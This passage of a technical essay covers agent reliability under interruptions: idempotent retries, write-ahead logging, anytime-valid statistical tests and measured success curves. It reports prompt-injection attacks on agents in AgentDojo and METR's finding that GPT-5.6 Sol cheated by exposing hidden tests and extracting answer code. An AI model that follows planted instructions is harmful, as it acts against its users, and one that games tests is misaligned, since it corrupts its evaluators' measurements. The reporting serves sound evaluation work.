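In a hypothetical example from Liu and colleagues with 100 steps, ρ = 1/2, α = 0.02% and up to 12 attempts per step, the bound is above 95.6% and the system needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. More than half of the remaining failure probability comes from runs that use up all 12 attempts at some step. Those runs leave a correct but unfinished prefix that is still useful to the user. The chance that the saved work contains an error is at most 2%.

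Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't test this guarantee. They paired mathematics problems and asked models to solve the second problem after the first. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time without any material from the first, 57.2% with the first answer, and 58.3% with the reasoning as well. But the problems in a pair were unrelated, so the first answer was no use for solving the second. The prompts also had different instructions, which may explain the difference in success rates.

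### A payment without a confirmation

Voting and checking protect the agent's record of its work. They don't show whether an action in the outside world took place.

An action is atomic if it either takes full effect or has no effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) also requires that the response to an atomic tool call correctly report which of the two happened. Many real tools do not guarantee this. A bulk update may change 60 of 100 records, and a server may finish a request after the agent has stopped waiting for it.

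Suppose an agent asks a bank to pay a supplier $500, and no reply arrives within 30 seconds. The request may have been lost, the bank may have made the payment but its confirmation was lost, or the bank may still be processing the request. The agent can't tell which. If it sends the request again, the supplier may be paid twice, but if it doesn't, the supplier may not be paid at all. Stopping the agent at this point doesn't recall the request, and the only accurate report is that the outcome is unknown.

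The agent can look up the payment in the bank's records. If the payment is there, the agent knows it went through. If it isn't, the request may still be on its way, or the records may be a few seconds out of date.

Retrying is safe if the action is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a customer's status to "active" is idempotent, but paying a supplier isn't. The bank can make payments idempotent by accepting an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to the request and repeats with every retry. If the bank has already processed a request with that key, it doesn't pay again.

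The agent should save the key before it sends the first request, or a new run might create a different key and pay twice. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the action, its contents and a time window. If a crash erased the key and a new run computed it again in a later window, the key would be different and the bank would treat the retry as a new payment.

### What the two generals problem rules out

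The two generals problem is a result about communication over an unreliable channel. Two generals on opposite hills win only if they attack together. They communicate by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. The first general sends an order to attack at dawn but doesn't know whether it arrived. The second can send a confirmation but then doesn't know whether that arrived. However many confirmations they exchange, whoever sends the last one can't know whether it arrived.

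Suppose some set of rules always led both generals to the same decision, and that both attacked if every message got through. If the enemy captured only the last messenger, the general who sent that message would notice no difference and attack, so the other general would have to attack too. The same argument applies to each earlier message in turn, so both generals would attack even if no message got through and the second never received an order.

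So if any message can be lost, no protocol can guarantee that both sides make the same decision by a deadline when they must act if all goes well and must never act without an order. For the payment, no protocol can guarantee that when the run ends, the agent has recorded "paid" if and only if the bank has paid.

Despite this result, the bank can still ensure on its own that it pays at most once, by storing keys. The chance of a disagreement at the deadline may also be tiny. The agent can eventually find out whether the bank paid if a retry and its reply both get through, but an interruption can take away the time it needs to wait for the reply.

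### Checking before a retry

Mansoor and colleagues tested how much it helps to check the outside system before retrying. An agent based on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite carried out two simulated office tasks. One was to create a customer record, set it to active and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. The simulator introduced timeouts, out-of-date readings, partial updates and conflicts with other changes. The chance of a timeout was 5%, 20% or 35%, depending on the fault level.

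One version of the agent retried after an error without checking. The other first checked whether the intended result was already in place, retried at most once, and attached an idempotency key. Each figure in the table comes from 25 runs.

| Task | Faults | Success: plain retry | Success: check first | Runs with duplicates: plain retry | Runs with duplicates: check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
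| Customer | low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

Duplicates fell in every setting. Mansoor and colleagues call the reduction significant in all of them, but the p-values for the customer task were 0.0502 at the low fault level and 0.0622 at the medium level, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

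The success rates overstate how well the runs went. The formal success condition for the customer task covers the customer's status and activation date but not the number of messages, so a run could count as a success even if the customer got two. The remaining duplicates are also odd, because a server that recognises repeated keys should prevent them. Perhaps the model sometimes issued the same action again as a new call.

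In a separate test on the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in 20%, compared with 72% and 28% for the full method and 58% and 42% for plain retrying. Most of the benefit seems to come from the check. The gap between checking alone and the full method may be due to chance, but a retry does create another opportunity for something to go wrong.

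The check can also return "unknown" if the outside system may not have updated yet. The wrapper then waits and checks again, but if it runs out of attempts, it reports a failure even though the action may have succeeded. Reporting "unknown" would be safer for an agent that may be stopped at any time, because a false failure report could lead someone to repeat a payment.

### Logs, checkpoints and compensating actions

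A new run that takes over from a stopped one has to find out what the old run was doing. Databases handle this with a write-ahead log. Before making a change, the database writes a description of it to storage that survives a crash. After a restart, it uses the log to finish or reverse any incomplete change. A system can also restart from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of its whole state. It can offset an earlier action with a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment.

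*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe et al., 2026) explains why these methods don't transfer easily to agents. An agent may run arbitrary code, with no predefined way to reverse it. Saving the agent's own memory is easy, but checkpointing a company's live systems might require everyone else to stop working during the copy. Restoring that copy later would also erase any changes other people had made since.

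The LogAct system adapts the write-ahead log. The agent writes each intended action to a shared log. Programs called voters examine the action, and another program records whether to go ahead. A component called the executor carries out the action only after it is approved, then logs the result. At most one action is in progress at a time, so after a crash the only action whose outcome is uncertain is one that has approval but no logged result. That action may still be large, such as running code that processes thousands of files.

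If the executor in the earlier example crashes after sending the payment request but before logging the result, the log looks the same whether or not the bank has paid, so LogAct doesn't automatically repeat the last action. Instead, a language model reads the log, checks the outside systems to see how far the action got, and proposes steps to finish or reverse it. Voters review these steps too. The old executor may still be running after losing its network connection, so the system has to block its access to outside services or rely on services that tolerate repeated requests.

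Balakrishnan and colleagues tested recovery on a task in which an agent computed a checksum for each of 2,000 folders, which normally took one or two minutes. They repeated the task until a run took more than three minutes. This was the eighth run, and they stopped it after 1,184 folders. A recovery agent read the log, counted the finished entries in the output file and found 816 folders left. It also replaced the original code's very slow method of listing files. The investigation took 31 seconds, and the remaining folders took 0.36 seconds.

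This was a single recovery on an easy task. Repeating a checksum would have been harmless because computing one changes nothing else, and the output file had a line for every finished folder. A half-finished database migration may leave no such list. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee recovery to a clean state, because recovery depends on a language model's judgement. The log is small, at about 80 kilobytes for a 30-second task, most of it the agent's initial instructions.

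### Actions that no rollback can undo

A rollback can only restore data that the system controls. It can't recall an email, make someone forget a password they have seen, or bring back a file if no copy exists. Compensating actions sometimes help, but they don't restore the original state. A company can change a leaked password, but an intruder may already have used it. A supplier can refund a mistaken payment, unless it has gone bankrupt.

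Besides giving the agent a private copy to work in, a developer can have it leave irreversible actions until the end. This doesn't work if the agent needs a reply to an email before it can continue. The run can also be cut off during the final actions, for example after 20 of 50 emails, so the agent should log each email before and after sending it.

Any check on an irreversible action has to come before the action. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested LogAct's voters, which make such checks, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in the agent's environment tries to make it do things the user didn't ask for. Without a voter, an older model carried out 48.2% of the attacks. A voter with fixed rules reduced this to 1.4%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 81.4% to 49.5%. Adding a language model that could overrule the fixed rules raised task completion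 to 78.4% and left the attack rate at 1.4%. The attacks that still succeeded required only a text response, so there was no action for the voters to block. These results are probably optimistic, because a language model had written the rules after looking at the older model's runs on the same benchmark.

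## Error bounds that hold at every stopping time

Developers usually repeat a check on an agent after every step or every task, and the risk of a wrong verdict grows with each check, as it did for the verifier that checked ten wrong programs in a row. If a test has a 5% chance of a false signal each time, an evaluator who runs up to 20 independent checks and stops at the first signal has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of stopping on a false one.

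### Repeated looks at the same data

In practice, the looks share data. An evaluator who tests an agent's success rate after 10 tasks and again after 20 uses the first 10 results twice, so a lucky streak that causes a false signal at the first look often causes another at the second. Because false signals tend to occur together, the chance of getting at least one is lower than it would be if the looks were independent. If all 20 looks always produced the same result, the chance would stay at 5%. For 20 equally spaced looks at the running average of normally distributed data, it is about 25%.

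Overlap doesn't help an evaluator who never has to stop. The running average of pure noise will eventually stray from its true value by more than any fixed number of standard errors, so a false signal is certain. In 1954 Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Ramdas and colleagues, who quote him, also cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant. In a later account of a well-known study on "power posing", its lead author described running about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checking the effect along the way, which had seemed at the time like a way to save money. A developer who keeps adding test tasks until the new version of an agent beats the old one is doing the same thing.

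The evaluator could divide the 5% among the looks, allowing each of 20 looks a false-signal rate of 0.25%. By the union bound, the total false-signal rate is then at most 5%, however the looks are correlated. But this method is needlessly conservative when the looks share much of their data. Unlike an e-process, it also requires the evaluator to plan the looks in advance.

### Testing a hypothesis by betting against it

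Suppose a vendor wants to show that an agent succeeds on more than 80% of tasks. The null hypothesis is that the agent's chance of success on each task is at most 80%, whatever happened on the earlier ones. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against this hypothesis. Each success multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.1, and each failure multiplies it by 0.6.

If the chance of success on the next task is p, the expected multiplier is

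1.1p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.5p.

This equals 1 when p = 0.8 and is less than 1 when p is lower. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler's expected wealth therefore never grows, so great wealth is evidence that the hypothesis is false. After 31 successes in a row, the gambler has 19.2 units, and the 32nd success raises this to 21.1. A failure cancels a little more than five successes, so an agent that fails once needs 37 successes to take the gambler past 20.

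The gambler's wealth is an e-process for this hypothesis. Each multiplier is the probability of an outcome at an alternative success rate of 88% divided by its probability at 80%, which gives 0.88/0.80 = 1.1 for a success and 0.12/0.20 = 0.6 for a failure. The wealth is therefore a likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable the results are at 88% than at 80%. If the true rate is 88%, no other fair bet makes the logarithm of wealth grow faster on average.

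A badly chosen bet keeps its error bound but may never gain enough wealth to reject a false hypothesis. If the agent's true success rate is 82%, the hypothesis is false, yet the tester's wealth tends to shrink, because wealth from this bet grows in the long run only if the rate is above about 84.3%. The tester can hedge by splitting the initial unit among several bets, aimed for instance at rates of 82%, 88% and 95%. The combined wealth is still an e-process. But reporting only the best of several bets, which Ramdas and colleagues call "e-hacking", invalidates the guarantee.

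A bolder gambler could stake everything on each task, multiplying wealth by 1.25 after a success and by 0 after a failure. This bet is also fair at an 80% success rate, and the gambler's wealth passes 20 after only 14 straight successes. However, after one failure the gambler has nothing left to bet and cannot recover.

The order of the tasks matters too. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40 easy tasks and then on half of 40 hard ones. Its overall success rate is 75%, but the wealth passes 20 at task 32. The exact hypothesis is false, since the chance of success on the easy tasks is above 80%. However, a customer who takes the result to cover all 80 tasks will be misled. Drawing tasks at random from those that users bring prevents this.

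E-processes don't require independent results, because each bet only has to be fair given what came before. They therefore suit steps within a run, where each step depends on the previous ones. Developers use them to stop sampling when repeated answers agree, to abandon runs that look likely to fail, and to decide when to release a checked answer.

### Ville's inequality

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler in such a game has little chance of ever becoming rich. If wealth starts at 1, never becomes negative, and never grows in expectation, then

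P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

With α = 5%, the threshold is 20. The vendor can check the wealth after every task and claim a success rate above 80% as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the vendor makes this claim is at most 5%, however long the test lasts.

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 20, or after N tasks if it hasn't. No bet raises the expected wealth, and the wealth stays constant once the gambler stops, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. This is a simple case of the optional stopping theorem. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 is 20 or more with probability at most 1/20, since otherwise those cases alone would raise the average above 1. The final wealth is at least 20 exactly when the gambler reaches 20 within N tasks, so the probability of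 reaching 20 within N tasks is at most 1/20. This holds for every N, so it also holds for a test with no time limit.

De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, calculate how far the true error probability falls below the bound. The gap comes from wealth that jumps past the threshold, bets that are worse than fair, and wealth still held by gamblers who have not crossed when the test ends. For an agent with a success rate of exactly 80%, the bets above are fair and a gambler who never reaches 20 eventually loses nearly everything, so only the jump contributes to the gap. One success adds 10%, so the wealth is below 22 when it crosses 20. The probability of ever crossing therefore lies between 1/22 and 1/20, which makes the 5% bound nearly exact in this game.

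When a test has a maximum length, it can use a lower threshold and still keep its error rate below 5%. In one example, de la Peña and colleagues test whether a coin is fair against the alternative that it lands heads 60% of the time, with at most 150 tosses. A threshold of 20 gives a false-signal rate of 2.95% and detects the biased coin 64% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 13.15 raises the false-signal rate to 4.99% and the detection rate to 71%. A developer could likewise lower the threshold for an agent with a firm cap on its steps. But if someone later extends the cap and the test continues with the lower threshold, the error rate can rise above 5%.

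### Confidence sequences

An evaluator may want a range of plausible success rates instead of a verdict on one of them. This takes a separate game against each candidate rate p. Let a success multiply the wealth by 1.1 in every game and a failure multiply it by

1 − 0.1p/(1 − p),

which makes the bet fair when the success rate is p. For p = 0.8, this gives the earlier multiplier of 0.6. (The games only work for rates up to 10/11, because above that a failure would make the wealth negative.) The evaluator rejects a rate once the wealth in its game reaches 20, and the rates not yet rejected form the confidence set.

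Suppose the agent fails the first task and succeeds on the next 39. The wealth in the game against p is then

41.1 × (1 − 0.1p/(1 − p)),

which is at least 20 for every p up to about 83.7%. The evaluator can therefore report a success rate above 83.7%.

Of the many games, only the one against the true rate can cause an error, which happens if the evaluator rejects that rate. Ville's inequality limits the probability of this to 5%, so with probability at least 95% the true rate stays in the confidence set throughout the test, however long it lasts.

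Statisticians call such a series of sets a confidence sequence. For an ordinary confidence interval, the 95% applies only to each sample size separately. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that the difference is whether "for all t" is inside or outside the probability statement.

An interval that holds at every stopping time is wider than one for a fixed sample size. If the evaluator had fixed the number of tasks at 40 in advance, an exact one-sided 95% interval for 39 successes would have started at about 88.7%. The methods in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* produce intervals less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over sample sizes that span five orders of magnitude.

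### Interruptions linked to the outcome

An interruption can depend on more than the results so far. Suppose the test machine crashes whenever the agent is about to fail a task, so the log always ends just before the first failure. This moment is not a stopping time, because nobody could recognise it from the earlier results.

Ville's inequality still applies, because it limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20, including at the moment of the crash. If the agent's success rate is 80%, the probability that the log contains 32 or more successes is 0.8³², or less than 0.1%.

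The bound on expected wealth, however, fails. The log ends after exactly k successes with probability 0.2 × 0.8ᵏ, and the wealth is then 1.1ᵏ. The expected wealth at the crash is therefore

0.2 × (1 + 0.88 + 0.88² + …) = 0.2/0.12,

or about 1.67, although it would be at most 1 at any true stopping time. The equivalence between stopping times and all other moments, which holds for error probabilities, therefore does not extend to expected values, as Ramdas and colleagues prove in their work on admissible methods.

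The difference matters when an evaluator uses the amount of wealth, not just whether it crossed the threshold. Evaluators can combine separate tests by multiplying their final wealths, as when pooling clinical trials. If ten tests all ended in such crashes, the product would reach 20 about 70% of the time, even though the agent's success rate was only 80%. Using each test's highest wealth, chosen in hindsight, causes the same problem, because the running maximum of an e-process is not an e-process.

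Even Ville's inequality gives no protection if the tester restarts the machine, skips the task that crashed it and continues the same game. The log would then contain only successes, and the wealth would certainly pass 20 at the 32nd success. To keep the bets fair, the tester has to count every task that crashes the machine as a failure.

### When time runs out below the threshold

Suppose the deadline comes after 26 straight successes, when the wealth is 11.9. The vendor can't claim a success rate above 80% at the 5% level, but can still report an anytime-valid p-value of 1/11.9, or 8.4%. If the hypothesis were true, the probability of the wealth ever reaching 11.9 would be at most 8.4%. But a vendor who promised customers an error rate of 5% can't raise it to 8.4% after seeing the result.

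The same problem is more serious when the e-process decides whether to release an answer, as in Cho and Sun's system. A user who interrupts such a run at a wealth of 11.9 finds an uncertified answer. If the system released its current answer whenever it was interrupted, as though the answer had passed, every interrupted run on an infeasible task would end in a false release, and the 5% bound would no longer apply.

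The guarantee still holds if the system abstains or marks the answer as uncertified. With marking, the bound applies to the mark, so at most 5% of infeasible tasks ever receive a certified answer. Marking is more useful than abstaining for someone who can check the answer, such as a programmer who can read the code, but it is dangerous if the answer goes straight into another program that ignores the mark.

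The system can save its best answer so far, as an anytime algorithm does, and separately record whether it has a certificate. It should also record what the certificate covers. A certificate for a hypothesis about the task does not directly certify any particular answer. If the hypothesis was about one answer and the agent later revises it, the revised answer needs its own evidence.

In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), language model agents design and run experiments to test a scientific claim, and multiply together the evidence from each one. If they reach the limit on experiments before the product reaches the threshold for validation, the claim remains unvalidated, though it may still be true.

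A tester can make some use of wealth below the threshold. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) proves a version of Ville's inequality with a random threshold when the test stops. The tester rejects the hypothesis if the wealth reaches 20, as usual. If the test stops before then, the tester draws U uniformly between 0 and 1 and rejects if the wealth is at least 20U. If the test stops at a wealth of 11.9, the tester rejects about 60% of the time.

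The overall error rate remains at most 5%, because a wealth of w below 20 leads to rejection with probability w/20 and the expected wealth is at most 1. But this bound on expected wealth is guaranteed only at a true stopping time. With the crashing machine, the tester would wrongly reject the hypothesis about 8% of the time. Users may also object to a certificate that depends on a random draw, and the guarantee fails if someone draws again after an unwelcome result.

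### The cost in sample size

How long a test takes depends on how fast the wealth grows. For a likelihood ratio, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, show that the expected number of observations needed to reach a threshold b is approximately ln b divided by the growth rate, which is the average increase in the logarithm of wealth per observation. If the agent's true success rate is 88%, the growth rate is

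0.88 ln 1.1 + 0.12 ln 0.6 ≈ 0.0226.

Dividing ln 20 by this gives 133 tasks, and overshooting the threshold adds one or two more. A fixed-size test at the same 5% level needs about 180 tasks, by the usual normal approximation, to have a 90% chance of detecting a success rate of 88%.

For other success rates, the table compares the bet with multipliers 1.1 and 0.6 against the fixed-size test, which always uses 180 tasks.

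| True success rate | Average number of tasks for the bet to reach 20 | Chance that the fixed-size test detects a rate above 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | at least 95% of tests never reach it | 5% (a false signal) |
| 85% | about 700 | about half |
| 88% | about 135 | about 90% |
| 95% | about 47 | nearly 100% |

The bet saves many tasks if the agent is much better than 80%. If the agent is only slightly better, this bet is slow, and one aimed at a lower rate would be faster. If the agent is no better than 80%, the test usually continues until the budget runs out. The number of tasks needed also varies widely around its average. At a true rate of 88%, only about three tests in four will have reached 20 by task 180. A vendor who can run exactly 180 tasks and has no use for an early result should therefore choose the fixed-size test.

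*Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports a similar trade-off. A fixed-size test at the 1% level needed 2,676 observations to detect an effect with probability 95%. An anytime-valid test checked only after observation 2,676 would detect it with probability 73%. But when the evaluator could check after each observation and continue if necessary, the anytime-valid test needed fewer observations on average.

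A tester who knows the maximum sample size can avoid some of this loss. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) shows how to turn any fixed-size test into an anytime-valid one that reaches the same decision at the planned end. After each observation, the tester calculates the probability that the fixed-size test will reject the hypothesis, assuming the hypothesis is true. For example, a test might reject a success rate of 80% if the agent succeeds on all 14 tasks. The probability of rejection is then 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%, at the start and 0.8⁴, or 41%, after ten successes. Each success multiplies it by 1.25 and a failure reduces it to zero, as in the bet that stakes everything on each task.

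Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, stop early when the predicted probability that the fixed-size test will reject passes a threshold. By Ville's inequality, if the fixed-size test has an error rate of 4% and the tester stops when this probability reaches 80%, the chance of ever stopping wrongly is at most 0.04/0.8, or 5%. The tester therefore has to make the fixed-size test slightly stricter to allow for early stopping. Holmes and Walker report near-optimal power and substantially fewer samples when the null hypothesis is false. Their method suits an agent with a hard limit of, say, 50 steps. If the user may keep extending the budget, there is no planned end from which to calculate the probability, and the tester has to use a bet that can continue indefinitely.

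## What measured success rates show about stopping points

A developer can measure how well an agent does at a given budget by stopping many runs at, say, 100,000 tokens and counting how many have delivered a correct answer. Repeating this at several budgets gives a success curve, which is a performance profile for answers that are either right or wrong.

### Success at each budget

The developer can reuse the same runs for every point on the curve. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which tested agents on cybersecurity and other tasks, simulated a range of token limits from finished runs. A run counted as a success at a given limit only if it ended in success and used no more tokens than the limit. Such a curve can't fall as the limit rises, because a run that succeeds within one million tokens also succeeds within two million.

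*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) instead cuts off a model's reasoning at several checkpoints, as Qi and colleagues did, and averages answer quality at each checkpoint over several samples of reasoning for the same task. This average can fall from one checkpoint to the next.

The two methods can score the same run differently. If a coding agent has a correct program at 50,000 tokens but keeps testing it until 90,000, the run counts as a failure at 60,000 under the first method and as a success under the second. The first method suits a system that returns nothing when interrupted, and the second suits one that returns its current answer. Both simulate a surprise interruption, not a limit that the agent knows from the start.

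A low success rate at a limit doesn't show that the limit caused the failures. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, one model had reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed tasks and another in 19%. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests agents on building a cheap substitute for a large language model, repeated the runs that had ended at the budget limit, this time without the limit. Some agents improved substantially, but most of the gap to the large model's performance remained.

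It also matters whether the budget is set in time or in tokens. *DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark on designing algorithms, measured the time and tokens that agents used. Across eleven models, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.47, so a model that uses few tokens may still be slow. The measured time also excluded any wait caused by the provider's usage limits, though that wait counts toward a user's deadline.

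Suppose an agent's measured success rate is 50% at some budget. This figure averages over the tasks in the test and over chance variation between runs on each task. Repeating runs reduces only the uncertainty from chance variation between runs. If a tester runs each of 100 tasks five times and the agent has a 50% chance of solving each task on any run, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, the same as for 500 independent runs. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, the standard error is 5 points, and the four extra runs per task do not reduce it.

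### Zero failures in 300 runs

Suppose an agent completes 300 runs at some budget without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is below 5% for any p above about 1%. The tester can report, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this bound, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

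The bound requires independent runs on tasks like those users will bring, and five runs on each of 60 tasks may fall well short of that. If the agent always gets the same result on a given task, the test contains only 60 independent results and the bound is about 5%.

The tester must also choose the budget before seeing the results. Suppose the tester tries 20 budgets, with 300 new runs at each, and the true failure rate is 1% at all of them. The chance that at least one budget shows no failures is about 63%. If the tester then picks a budget with no failures and promises a failure rate below 1%, the promise will be false.

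A simultaneous bound holds at all 20 budgets together, so it holds at whichever one the tester picks. Dividing the 5% among the budgets, as with repeated looks, raises the reported limit from 1% to 2%. Returning it to 1% takes about 600 failure-free runs at each budget. It takes much less testing to choose a budget from the first set of runs and then test that one on 300 new runs.

For a curve that counts only finished successes, there is also a band that covers every possible budget at once. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the measured curve from n independent runs is, with probability at least 1 − α, nowhere further from the true curve than

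√(ln(2/α) / (2n)).

With 300 runs and α = 5%, the band extends 7.8 percentage points either way. An ordinary 95% interval for one fixed budget extends at most about 5.7 points either way, so covering the whole curve adds surprisingly little width. But the band is far too wide to support a claim of 99% success. The inequality also applies only to curves that can never fall. A curve built from forced answers can fall, so the tester can instead fix a list of checkpoints and use the union bound.

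### Which runs a deadline cuts off

Suppose a tester gives an agent 100 tasks and ten minutes for each. The agent finishes the 70 easy tasks in time, with 95% accuracy. It runs out of time on the 30 hard ones, and the answers forced from those runs are right 30% of the time. The overall accuracy is

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 30% = 75.5%.

This describes neither group of runs. A user whose run has just hit the deadline should expect an accuracy of 30%, and the published figure is two and a half times that. A tester who left out the runs that hit the limit would mislead the user even more, by reporting 95%. (*DecompGym* keeps all 81 of its tasks in the denominator at every budget.)

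The 30% also depends on the deadline. With a two-minute limit, the agent would fail to finish some easy tasks, so the accuracy of the interrupted runs might well go up even though users were worse off. A developer should therefore report the accuracy of finished and interrupted runs separately at each time limit, and the number of runs in each group.

A deadline can also remove the most valuable answers. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) studied simulated laboratory decisions in which a model accepts or rejects a sample. If the model answers late, the system rejects the sample. A model's decision to reject therefore adds nothing, however quickly it arrives.

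One might estimate the value of such a model by multiplying the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of an answer. Suppose half the answers arrive on time, and these gain 0.05 over the fallback while the late ones would have gained 0.35. The average is 0.2, so the estimate is 0.1, but the model actually delivers only half of 0.05, or 0.025. In general, if a share t of the answers arrives on time, the estimate is too high by

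t(1 − t)(v_late − v_on),

where v_late and v_on are the average gains of late and on-time answers. (This assumes that every answer is in a valid format.)

Barazandeh and colleagues recorded Claude Haiku 5.5's answers to 1,200 new decisions and applied a deadline of 2.1 seconds. When the model reasoned before answering, its late answers were worth about 0.25 on average and its on-time answers about 0.05. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning were worth 0.53, but none arrived in time. The simple estimate of reasoning's value was about twice what reasoning delivered. Under that estimate, reasoning was about as valuable as answering directly, but it delivered less than half as much value as direct answers did.

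A repeat on 300 decisions confirmed the overestimate but not the ranking of the two modes. A related experiment with Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose direct answers were already good, detected no effect of the deadline on the advantage of reasoning. The size of the selection effect therefore has to be measured for each model and task.

The success rate at a given time limit also depends on how busy the server is. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on one graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The processor's total output tripled, but the share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. A curve of success rate against time, measured on an idle server, may therefore be useless when the server is busy.

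### One success in five, or five in five

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability 0.8 on each attempt, independently. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Evaluators call the first measure pass@5 and the second pass^5, and the two are easy to confuse.

A developer who runs the agent five times can benefit from a high pass@5 only if a verifier can recognise the correct answer. Pass^5 matters more to a company that sends the agent the same kind of request every day and needs it to work every time. For one run on one task, the relevant figure is the 80% success rate.

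The gap between the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in five attempts and the share it solves all five times shows how its failures are spread over tasks. An agent that always solves 80 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 20 scores 80% on both measures. An agent that solves each task 80% of the time has the same average success rate but scores 99.97% on the first measure and 33% on the second. The first agent is easier to manage, because a developer can find the 20 tasks it fails and avoid giving it those.

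Rabanser and colleagues measured this spread as part of a set of twelve metrics covering consistency, robustness, the predictability of failures, and safety. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on tasks from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

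Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all runs had the same result, 0.36 if four of the five succeeded and 0.04 if three did. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the score means little without the success rate beside it. Five runs also flatter the agent somewhat. A task that it solves exactly half the time should score 0, but in five runs it will score 0.2 on average.

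Consistency was low even though Rabanser and colleagues had turned off random word sampling where possible. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Their use of tokens and computation also varied a lot, especially on GAIA, so an agent that finishes a task within its budget on one run may run out on another.

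Over the two years of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. The models got better at estimating their average success rate, but this didn't always help them tell which runs had failed. For most models on τ-bench, discarding the agent's least confident answers worked no better than discarding answers at random, though it worked modestly better for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. All of these confidence ratings came from finished runs, and there's little reason to expect better ones from an agent halfway through a task.

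Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Measured success rates don't give this probability. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the definition doesn't yet apply to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which requests an agent will face, or what its operating conditions are.

### Time horizons and cheating

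METR, an organisation that tests AI models' capabilities, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

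The model often cheated. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent setup. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores these runs:

| Scoring of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
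|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the two larger estimates extend far beyond the longest tasks in the test. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

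The confidence intervals cover only sampling error, so they can't show which scoring rule is right. A stopping rule that relies on tests is just as vulnerable to an agent that cheats.

Even a reliable estimate of 11.3 hours wouldn't show that an agent can safely be stopped after that long. The estimate measures how long a task takes a human, and an agent may finish the same task in twenty minutes or spend two days on it. It also describes complete attempts at tasks of a certain length, so it doesn't show what state a longer task would be in after 11.3 hours.

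By definition, the agent fails half the time on tasks at its horizon. If failures occurred at a constant rate per hour of task length, a horizon of 11.3 hours would imply 80% success on tasks of about 3.6 hours and 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes. Real failure rates aren't constant, so a developer who needs 99% success has to test short tasks directly, with several hundred runs.

### Evaluations that may stop early

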